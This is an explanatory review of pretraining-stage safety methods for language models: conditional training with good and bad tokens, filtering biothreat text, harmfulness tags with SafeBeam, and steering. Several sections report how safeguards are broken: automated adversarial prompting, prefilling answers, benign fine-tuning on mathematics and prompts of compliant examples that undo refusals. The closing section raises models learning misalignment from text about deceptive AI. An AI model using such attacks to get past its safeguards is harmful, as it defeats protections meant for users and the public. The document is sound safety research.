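$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\, \exp\!\big(A(x^i_j)/\beta\big) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V_\theta(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big)^2.$$

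The second term trains the reward estimate. If the estimated reward after an abusive conversation is −0.6 and the next sentence's actual reward is −0.1, the advantage is 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, that sentence gets a weight of 1.65.

### Conditional training on a short document

Conditional training gave the best results overall, and a three-sentence match report can show how it works. The toxicity scores below are invented.

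| Sentence | Estimated probability that it is toxic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The match ended in a draw. | 0.0002 | Good |
| The referee is a worthless idiot. | 0.97 | Bad |
| Most fans left before midnight. | 0.0004 | Good |

The reward is the negative of the toxicity probability. Korbak and colleagues used a threshold equivalent to a probability of 0.00056, so the first and third sentences receive the good token and the second receives the bad one. The model trains on the labels and sentences as one continuous text. They left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

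To use the trained model, a developer puts the good token at the start and lets the model continue. The model has also learned to predict the tokens, so it could write a bad token itself and follow it with an insult. For toxicity and personal data, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. For Python, they blocked only the bad token, so the model could still write a good token before each new line, and they deleted these afterwards.

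The toxicity threshold was so strict that a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic would count as bad. The bad label therefore includes text that few readers would object to, and asking the model for good text means asking for text like the cleanest part of the corpus.

Earlier work on control tokens often labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked much better. A single label for the whole match report would mark either the insult as acceptable or two harmless sentences as unacceptable.

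### Why the bad text can stay

An ordinary model has to work out from the preceding words what kind of text it is continuing. Let $h$ be the preceding words, $w$ a possible next word and $k$ the kind of text. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid h)\, P(w \mid h, k).$$

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) uses this equation to compare text from Wikipedia and Reddit, but it applies equally well to good and bad sentences. Suppose that 10% of sentences beginning "The referee is" are bad, and that an insult comes next in 20% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the good ones. An ordinary model should assign an insult a probability of about 2.1%, while a model given the good token should assign it 0.1%.

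The bad sentences still contribute to training, because they adjust the same parameters as the good ones. The model can learn grammar, vocabulary and facts from an abusive forum post while associating the abuse with the bad token. The equation may also explain why an ordinary model is easy to provoke. A user who writes like an abusive forum member raises the probability the model assigns to the text being from an abusive forum. A label the user cannot change should limit this effect.

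Korbak and colleagues compare conditional training to the decision transformer, a 2021 method for learning from recorded behaviour. A decision transformer trains on sequences of rewards, situations and actions, and developers then prompt it for an action that goes with a high reward. In conditional training, which also learns from existing examples, the control token corresponds to the reward and the sentence to the action.

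Later research supports keeping some toxic text in pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With more 4chan text, the base models wrote more toxic text, but their internal activity also distinguished toxic from harmless text more clearly. When the researchers adjusted that activity during generation to suppress toxicity, models trained with 4chan text, up to a certain amount, became less toxic than those trained only on clean text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it does more damage.

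Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something, since a model cannot give instructions it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. The evidence for filtering toxic or generally harmful text is more mixed, because being able to recognise offensive text helps a model avoid producing it.

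### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each model saw 3.32 billion tokens, roughly one 1,800th of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The researchers tested each objective on three goals:

- **Avoiding toxic text.** The scorer was Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated.
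- **Avoiding personal data.** The scorer was Scrubadub, a program that looks for items such as email addresses and phone numbers. It also counted the names of people, places and organisations.
- **Following PEP8, the Python style guide.** The scorer was a program that counts style violations.

The human feedback in PHF is indirect. People rated the comments used to train the toxicity classifier and wrote the Python style guide, but nobody compared outputs from the pretrained models.

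The researchers tested each model by generating 4,096 short samples without a prompt and averaging their scores. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, a 92% reduction. Filtering also worked well and beat conditional training on Python style. With both methods, scores were still improving when training ended. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two goals, and the two regression methods helped only slightly.

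The researchers measured general ability in several ways, including KL divergence from GPT-3, which is lower when a model gives high probability to text that GPT-3 writes. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between this measure and toxicity, and no other objective clearly beat it on the other two goals. The measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, so it may understate the ability of models trained with PHF.

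They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a public benchmark:

| Pretraining objective | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
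| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of standard pretraining on both. It was slightly more accurate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but its samples were somewhat less varied.

The regression methods may have done badly on toxicity partly because of their training settings. After tuning, the researchers trained these two methods with batches 16 times as large as those for the other methods, which meant a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-data experiments, where every method used the same batch size, advantage-weighted regression slightly outscored standard pretraining.

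The results for code were worse. On HumanEval, where a model writes short programs that must pass tests, conditional training did worse than standard pretraining, and every other PHF method except unlikelihood matched or beat conditional training. Only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only when the researchers gave each model 100 attempts per problem. One possible cause is the labels, since PEP8 concerns how code looks rather than whether it works. Another is that a token preceded nearly every line of code in training, but during HumanEval the researchers supplied one good token at the start and blocked both tokens after that.

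### The same scorers in training and testing

The programs that labelled the training text also scored the results. If Detoxify misses a kind of insult, that insult gets a good label in training and a good score in the test. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore measures only the toxicity that Detoxify detects, and toxicity as people would judge it may have fallen less.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already described a way to reduce this problem. In one experiment, it screened a model's generated samples with one toxicity classifier so that a different scorer, Perspective API, could evaluate the results. A second scorer may make some of the same errors as the first, but it would at least catch errors that only the first makes.

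The problem is larger for personal data because Scrubadub also counted the names of places and organisations. A model could improve its score by naming fewer cities and companies, without becoming less likely to reveal someone's address. Korbak and colleagues report only the total, so readers cannot tell whether a better score reflects a gain in privacy or a general avoidance of names.

### Ten rounds of automated attacks

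The researchers also tested the models against prompts designed to draw out bad text. They used an InstructGPT model as the attacker and began with a pool of existing prompts. In each round, they measured how badly the target model responded to each prompt, picked four prompts, favoring the most successful, and had the attacker write 20 more like them, which they added to the pool. Each trial had ten rounds, and the researchers ran ten trials for every model and goal.

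After ten rounds of attacks, conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal data, responses from conditionally trained models scored up to ten times better than those from standard models. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. The attacks grew more effective against every method and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth round, so the final scores do not measure what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

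These results are averages over the whole pool, and a real attacker needs only one good prompt. The most effective prompts listed in the paper give a less consistent picture:

| Average score of responses to the most effective prompt (lower is better) | Standard pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

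When prompted with a list of email addresses, the conditionally trained model produced more personal data than the standard model did under its worst prompt. The Python scores are harder to compare, because they include violations in the attacker's own code.

The test also favoured PHF because the researchers had tuned the attack to work well against the standard model, and different settings might have worked better against the others. But they placed the good token before the attacker's prompt rather than directly before the response, which may have weakened its influence.

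The experiment tested base models completing sentences, so it was not a jailbreak test in the usual sense. It shows that conditional training makes a model less likely to continue bad text with more bad text, but not that it would stop an assistant from explaining how to do something dangerous.

### Feedback from the start or only at the end

To test whether timing matters, Korbak and colleagues switched standard models to each of the PHF objectives partway through pretraining. Some models switched after half of the tokens, leaving 1.66 billion for training with feedback, and others after 90%, leaving about 330 million. The researchers call the training after the switch fine-tuning, although it continues on the same web text in the same order.

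| When conditional training or the best late feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Personal-data score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Halfway through | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper lists the last run at 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the size of the whole training set. The set-up and figures imply that the run used about a tenth of that. The paper also describes using feedback from the start as two to three times as effective as the shortest run, but the scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

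Early feedback also made it harder for attacks to get toxic text or personal data out of the models. For personal data, a model trained with feedback throughout reached the same score after ten rounds of attacks as a fine-tuned model did after one.

The comparison favoured fine-tuning in one way, since even 10% of the training budget is far more than developers normally use for it. But the model that received feedback from early on was trained on ten times as many labelled tokens as the one that started last, so its better score could come from more feedback rather than earlier feedback. Korbak and colleagues connect the result to the quantity of feedback. A clearer test of timing would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one at the beginning of training and the other at the end.

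Late conditional training also started at a disadvantage because the researchers had to add the good and bad tokens to a vocabulary that the model had already learned. This made the model's scores worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which was nearly a third of the shortest run.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

All the fine-tuning in this comparison was supervised, meaning the models learned from existing text with scores attached. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method used in RLHF, but left out the results because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They report this in a footnote, without figures.

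The experiments therefore do not show that PHF beats RLHF. The failed runs may have failed because reinforcement learning is difficult with a model of this size, or because of the settings the researchers tried. Other groups had already used RLHF successfully on larger models, including InstructGPT. A fair test would train one model with PHF and another with the same architecture using standard pretraining followed by well-tuned RLHF, then judge both with a scorer that neither had used in training.

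*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the PHF experiments, draws the more limited conclusion that using feedback from the start tends to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning. It presents the methods as complements to RLHF as well as alternatives.

The thesis also argues that the two approaches have a similar goal. The best possible solution to the RLHF objective is

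$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Korbak interprets RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about what people prefer. Conditional training also conditions on preferences, but more directly, by labeling the next segment as good. Reward-weighted regression uses the same exponential factor as RLHF. In practice, RLHF differs from both because it scores the model's own responses rather than corpus text, so it can correct mistakes that the model makes but the corpus does not contain.

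Meta has since run reinforcement learning during pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model continue passages of web text, while a separate judge chose between its continuations and the original. Further pretraining with this method raised the average score on five safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1. Standard pretraining on the same corpus, which contained a lot of unsafe text, gave a score of 75.5. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, Tan and colleagues used different models to judge safety in training and in the tests.

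In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch. The safety score was 85.2 with standard pretraining and 97.5 with the new method. Most of this gain did not require a judge during training, because a model trained on safely rewritten text without one scored 96.7. The judge mattered more for writing quality. Safety scores alone can be misleading. One model that trained on its own continuations without a judge scored 99.5 because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

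These experiments compared the method with other kinds of pretraining, so they don't show whether preferences work better in pretraining than in a full RLHF stage. Nobody has yet shown in a matched experiment that they do.

### Control tokens in larger models

At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a similar idea in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They added either a toxicity score or a written instruction about toxicity to training samples. The instructions worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61% while preserving accuracy on five language tasks.

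Google added control tokens for toxicity to only a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite good results from this partial labelling, which would make the method cheaper. However, *Dolma* (2024), a survey of pretraining practices that accompanies an open corpus, notes that Google did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a major developer found control tokens practical, but there is little evidence of how much they contributed to the model.

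A model trained with labels can also come to depend on them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on documents that began with their web addresses. When a 1.6-billion-parameter model had trained only on text with addresses, its accuracy without an address fell from 42.7% to 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers solved this by leaving out the addresses for the last 10% of training. This model matched the average performance of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

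Web addresses can also control toxicity. Gao and colleagues repeated the unprompted toxicity test from the PHF experiments and found that starting the text with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. They scored the results with Detoxify, which had not been used to label their training data, so the result is better evidence that conditioning itself reduces toxicity. However, developers can learn little from it about preferences that do not match a website.

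Labels can help or hurt a model depending on the length of the prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined models trained on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short prompt, because the labels had made that skill less necessary. They did better when the prompt was long enough to make the kind of text clear.

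The largest tests of conditional training have aimed to improve ability rather than alignment. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five quality labels in front of each. Labelling selected maths and code data raised the average score of a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch from 43.1 to 48.7 on eight tests. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 32.8 to 37.7, the opposite of the PHF result. This suggests that conditional training does not inherently harm coding, and that labels for general quality may suit coding better than labels for style.

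Cui and colleagues also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already processed 18 trillion tokens. The results were less consistent at this stage. Compared with the same training without labels, training with labels raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered the score on MBPP, another coding test, by 4.7 points. In mathematics, the model trained with labels scored higher than the one trained without them but lower than the starting model, with GSM8K dropping from 92.1 to 87.5.

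Work on safety has used smaller models. Safety Pretraining, for example, added harmfulness tags to the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, among other measures.

### Keeping the control away from the prompt

In the original method, the control token and the user's words enter the model as one sequence, so an attacker's prompt can counteract the token. Castillo and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by giving their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, a second input for control signals. A separate network processes these signals, and the part of the model that generates text can use that network's output but cannot change it.

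They also replaced the two labels with 844, each of which can be positive, negative or absent. The labels come from features that the researchers found inside Google's Gemma 3 model and grouped by meaning. Developers do not have to choose in advance which behaviour to control, whereas Korbak and colleagues had to train a new model for each goal.

To test the design, the researchers made models write about particular concepts, then let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove the concept. After an automated search for effective prompts, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the concept requested in its prompt, kept 26%. A second attack, using reinforcement learning, removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 from a similar-sized Pythia model fine-tuned to follow such requests.

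These models differ in their pretraining, so a smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version of the new design and an ordinary model of almost the same size, using the same data and recipe. After the attacks on the prompt, the new design's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the ordinary model's were at most 0.83. This supports the claim that control learned in pretraining can resist prompts better than control added later, and it is stronger evidence than the 2023 comparison. The researchers tested control over topics and styles, but not whether the model refused harmful requests. An attacker who could alter the model's internal activity also removed much of the control.

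The extra control requires labelling the pretraining text, which Korbak and colleagues expected to take little compute compared with pretraining because a small classifier can do it. For Mancelle-3B, labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, but only because the model read the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The repeated text may also explain why Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia model.

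## Does safety training during pretraining stop harmful answers?

In conditional training, developers label objectionable text without rewriting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) also rewrote much of the harmful text and added examples of refusals. Their models gave harmful answers less often than a model with ordinary pretraining and the same safety fine-tuning. But about half of the best-known improvement came from adding harmfulness tags and a special way of generating answers. After further training on mathematics, even the safest model gave harmful answers to about one in 12 harmful requests.

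### Scoring and rewriting the web

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, following the recipe of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The training data combined educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

The researchers first scored web text for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, using two models. One was a small classifier trained on a sample that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The other was Qwen 2.5-7B, which was given the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Each text received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, but it was much too strict. It gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

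For text with scores from 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that explain why the material is sensitive. It used 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. The part printed in the paper leaves out the town and the date, so rewriting can lose facts it was meant to preserve.

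Text with a score of 4 or 5 became the basis for dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher". Llama then turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the model would also be trained on the same ideas outside conversations.

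Scoring adds a lot of computation when the model being trained is this small. By the usual approximations, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to process a token, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 10 billion. If Qwen processed the whole corpus, scoring took more computation than training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scoring would add about 3% to the training computation.

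### The harmfulness tag and SafeBeam

The researchers also inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of its length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Safe text never contains the tag, so a model should give the tag a probability of roughly 5% at each step if it is certain it is continuing unsafe text, and about 2.5% if it considers safe and unsafe text equally likely. The tag's probability gives a running estimate of how dangerous the text is.

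SafeBeam, a version of beam search, uses this estimate when the model answers. Beam search extends several partial answers by one token at a time and keeps the most probable results at each step. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then chooses the most probable of the rest.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the search has room for one partial answer. With invented figures, the two candidates might look like this:

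| Candidate | Probability of the candidate | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Starts giving instructions | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| Starts to refuse | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the instructions, because they are three times as probable. SafeBeam discards them and keeps the refusal.

The rule compares candidates with one another and has no fixed limit, so if both candidates started giving instructions, with tag probabilities of 0.040 and 0.045, SafeBeam would still keep one. On a harmless request, it would also discard half the candidates, possibly including the best one. SafeBeam needs extra computation to look one token ahead, and it protects users only if their provider has switched it on.

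### What the data and SafeBeam each contributed

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages. First, they gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. They then fine-tuned every model on ordinary conversations and safety examples, and tested it with harmful requests from four public benchmarks. Finally, they trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the requests.

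| Attack success rate | Standard pretraining | Safety data | Safety data and SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The headline result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8.4%, comes from the last row. The safety data accounts for 15.8 points of that fall, and the step to SafeBeam for another 14.7. The second step probably includes the effect of the tags, because SafeBeam needs a model trained with them, while the 23.0% rate before that step matches the result of an experiment that added only rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons.

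Ordinary safety fine-tuning had a much larger effect than any of the pretraining changes, reducing the standard model's rate of harmful answers from 44.1% to 1.6%. That left less than two percentage points for safety pretraining to remove. But the test prompts were mostly plain requests, and good results on them are weak evidence of resistance to determined attacks.

The researchers describe the increase in harmful answers from safety-pretrained models after mathematics training as marginal. That is fair only for the version with SafeBeam, whose rate rose from 0.0% to 8.3%. Without SafeBeam, the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The standard model returned to 88% of its rate as a base model, and the safety-pretrained model to 80%. These percentages are rough because the base models were tested on different prompts, but they suggest that mathematics training undid most of the safety fine-tuning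 in both models. The safety-pretrained model did better largely because it gave fewer harmful answers as a base model.

The standard model received nearly the same supervised instruction tuning, including the safety examples, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. But the experiment included no model trained with RLHF or DPO, so it shows an advantage only over supervised fine-tuning.

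### Which kinds of text helped

To separate the effects of the data, the researchers added one kind at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral-education articles | 23.0% |

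The paper's discussion credits the moral-education articles with the largest gain and gives the final rate as 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%. On either figure, the articles helped less than the rewritten text (10.2 points) or the refusals (8.5 points). However, the articles were added last, when there was less left to improve, so their measured gain might have been larger in a different order.

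Maini and colleagues also compared tagging during pretraining with tagging only during fine-tuning. After mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with the early tags and about 30% with the late ones. They conclude that a model needs to learn the tag early. However, the model with late tags had standard pretraining, while the 8% appears to be the result for the full recipe, including the rewritten text and refusals, so some of the difference may come from that data. Testing a model with the safety data in pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning would have separated the two effects.

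General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine tests was 42.8% with the original text and 42.9% with all the safety data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, possibly because rewriting the text removed some facts. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Models this small are poorly suited to measuring an alignment tax because they have little ability to lose on some tests. On MMLU, for example, they scored between 27% and 29%, while guessing would score 25%.

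The evidence on over-refusal is also encouraging but limited. The researchers tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found that the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the standard one, but they acknowledge in the introduction a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal. The chart of results covers only ordinary generation, and the table of general ability covers only changes to the data. Neither includes SafeBeam, which most needs both tests because it interferes with every answer.

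### Why removing harmful text can backfire

Training only on safe text raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%, and the researchers suggest that a model needs to have seen harmful material to respond well to it. Much of the same team later found a similar pattern in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). With ordinary generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four they compared. It was also slightly less capable, averaging 36.1% against 37.2% for the model that received safety data throughout, though nearly all of that gap came from TriviaQA.

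*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the 2025 experiment that added posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text, offers an explanation. A language model represents far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ with its closest neighbour as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

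where each $v$ is a direction of length one. Suppose that toxicity overlaps most with medical vocabulary, and the value is 0.9. Steering the model's activity ten units away from toxicity also moves it nine units along the direction for medical vocabulary. If the overlap is 0.5, the side effect is only five units.

In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, rare features overlapped more with others than common ones did. As the rare features became more frequent in the training data, their overlap fell sharply towards the common features' average of about 0.8. Filtering would make toxicity a rare feature, so if the same holds, it would overlap more with other features.

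Results from the 1-billion-parameter models partly supported this idea. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. Adding 4chan text to pretraining raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it increased the number of heads whose classifiers were especially accurate. Those heads matter more than the average because the steering method adjusts only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

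The effect on the models' output was much larger. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text | Loss, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
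| SFT | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The two models are better compared at a similar loss than at the same steering strength, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. At a loss of about 2.87, the 4chan model still had lower toxicity (8.2) than the clean model (19.8). This advantage also appears with DPO but almost disappears with SFT.

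Adding toxic text to the pretraining data is therefore useful only if developers correct the model afterwards, and only with some correction methods. Without steering, an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded on about 80% of requests against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the model trained on clean data and 38.5% against the model trained with added toxic text.

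The experiment is a limited guide to safety pretraining, partly because offensive language is a different problem from willingness to help with a crime. The researchers chose 10% 4chan text because it gave the lowest toxicity with steering, and larger amounts worked less well. The models with 4chan text also trained on slightly more data overall.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which removed text about biological threats. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens.

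Their filter begins with a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. The simplest version discards the rest, while the two-stage version uses a small classifier to check them and keeps those it classifies as harmless. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% as much computation as training, because the classifier checked so few documents.

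The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about relevant but relatively harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one of the filtered models scored 33.9%. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered model lost one point on MMLU and did about as well as or slightly better than the unfiltered model on three other general tests.

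The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could. But an attacker may not need to train the model, because the filtered models successfully used a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

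Replacing the missing knowledge with false information did not help. The researchers generated documents full of incorrect biology and added them late in pretraining. The models often scored higher on the dangerous topics afterwards, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Knowledge and willingness

*Deep Ignorance* reconciles these results by separating knowledge from propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. Propensities don't depend on so few documents. A model could learn to be insulting from novels and news reports, and any model that has learned to follow instructions may also follow harmful ones.

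To test this, the researchers compared two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one with standard pretraining and one trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt through fine-tuning, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt that included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both findings fit the distinction, though they come from models with only 1.7 billion parameters.

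A narrow filter may not remove dangerous knowledge, because a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects in *Beyond Safe Data*. They count a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but a statement that heart failure can be caused by drug B as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

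The researchers trained small models on this world and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then tried to get past the refusals, either by writing the first word of the answer for the models or by training them further on harmless data.

| Treatment of the harmful statements | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
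| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, along with every mention of a harmful effect | Near zero | Near zero |

A model trained with only the harmful statements removed could still reverse the safe ones. Removing every mention of a harmful effect worked, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was similarly broad, removing technical discussion of a subject as well as instructions for misusing it. It caused little measured loss of general ability because most general knowledge does not depend on that subject. Reversal is unusually easy in the drug world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real text.

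Rewriting did worse than filtering here, whereas Maini and colleagues found the opposite. Rewriting may have done worse because a warning leaves the connection between the drug and the harm in the text. That connection could help a model understand why a request is dangerous, but an attacker who gets past the refusal could still get the information.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

Li, Tang and colleagues propose that models also learn to check text as they write it. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier labels each passage of roughly 100 words, and the researchers insert the label directly after the passage. The training text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop. Maini and colleagues' tags appear at random positions and can come before the harmful words, which makes them less useful for judging what the model has just written. The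 newer method also works with ordinary generation, without SafeBeam.

In the drug world, this method reduced the two success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%. With real web text, the researchers compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on the verdicts throughout with models trained on them only in fine-tuning. Early exposure increased the share of unsafe responses recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%. It also led to slightly more false alarms, with the share of unsafe verdicts that were correct falling from 97.8% to 94.9%. This is a cleaner test of early labels than the one in *Safety Pretraining*, which also seems to have changed the rest of the pretraining data.

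When the experiment was repeated with models of up to 4 billion parameters, attacks succeeded least often at every size against models that saw verdicts in pretraining. But among models that saw verdicts only in fine-tuning, the larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, which narrowed the gap. Much larger models might learn most of what they need from fine-tuning, or from verdicts in only the last part of pretraining, which would be cheaper.

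Researchers have tested the full *Safety Pretraining* recipe only at 1.7 billion parameters. In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues described the resulting model, SafeLM, as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Their tests confirmed that SafeLM almost never complies with direct harmful requests after fine-tuning, but their standard model almost never did either, which again leaves little room for safety pretraining to help on easy tests.

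Commercial developers have mostly described simpler filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. The developers did the rest of the model's safety training with SFT and reinforcement learning on a separate copy, then transferred what that copy had learned to the final model.

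Discarding text may also hurt performance more as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training can benefit even from text that developers normally reject as low-quality. The paper studied quality, not harm, but if the same is true of harmful text, larger models would benefit more from having it labelled or rewritten than from having it removed.

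## Does what a model reads about AI change how it behaves?

Web text contains a lot about AI, from films in which machines turn on their makers to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Post-training then teaches the model that it is an AI assistant. If the model bases that role on what it has read about AIs, warnings about dangerous AI could help make the model dangerous. *Alignment Pretraining*, the 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, following a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

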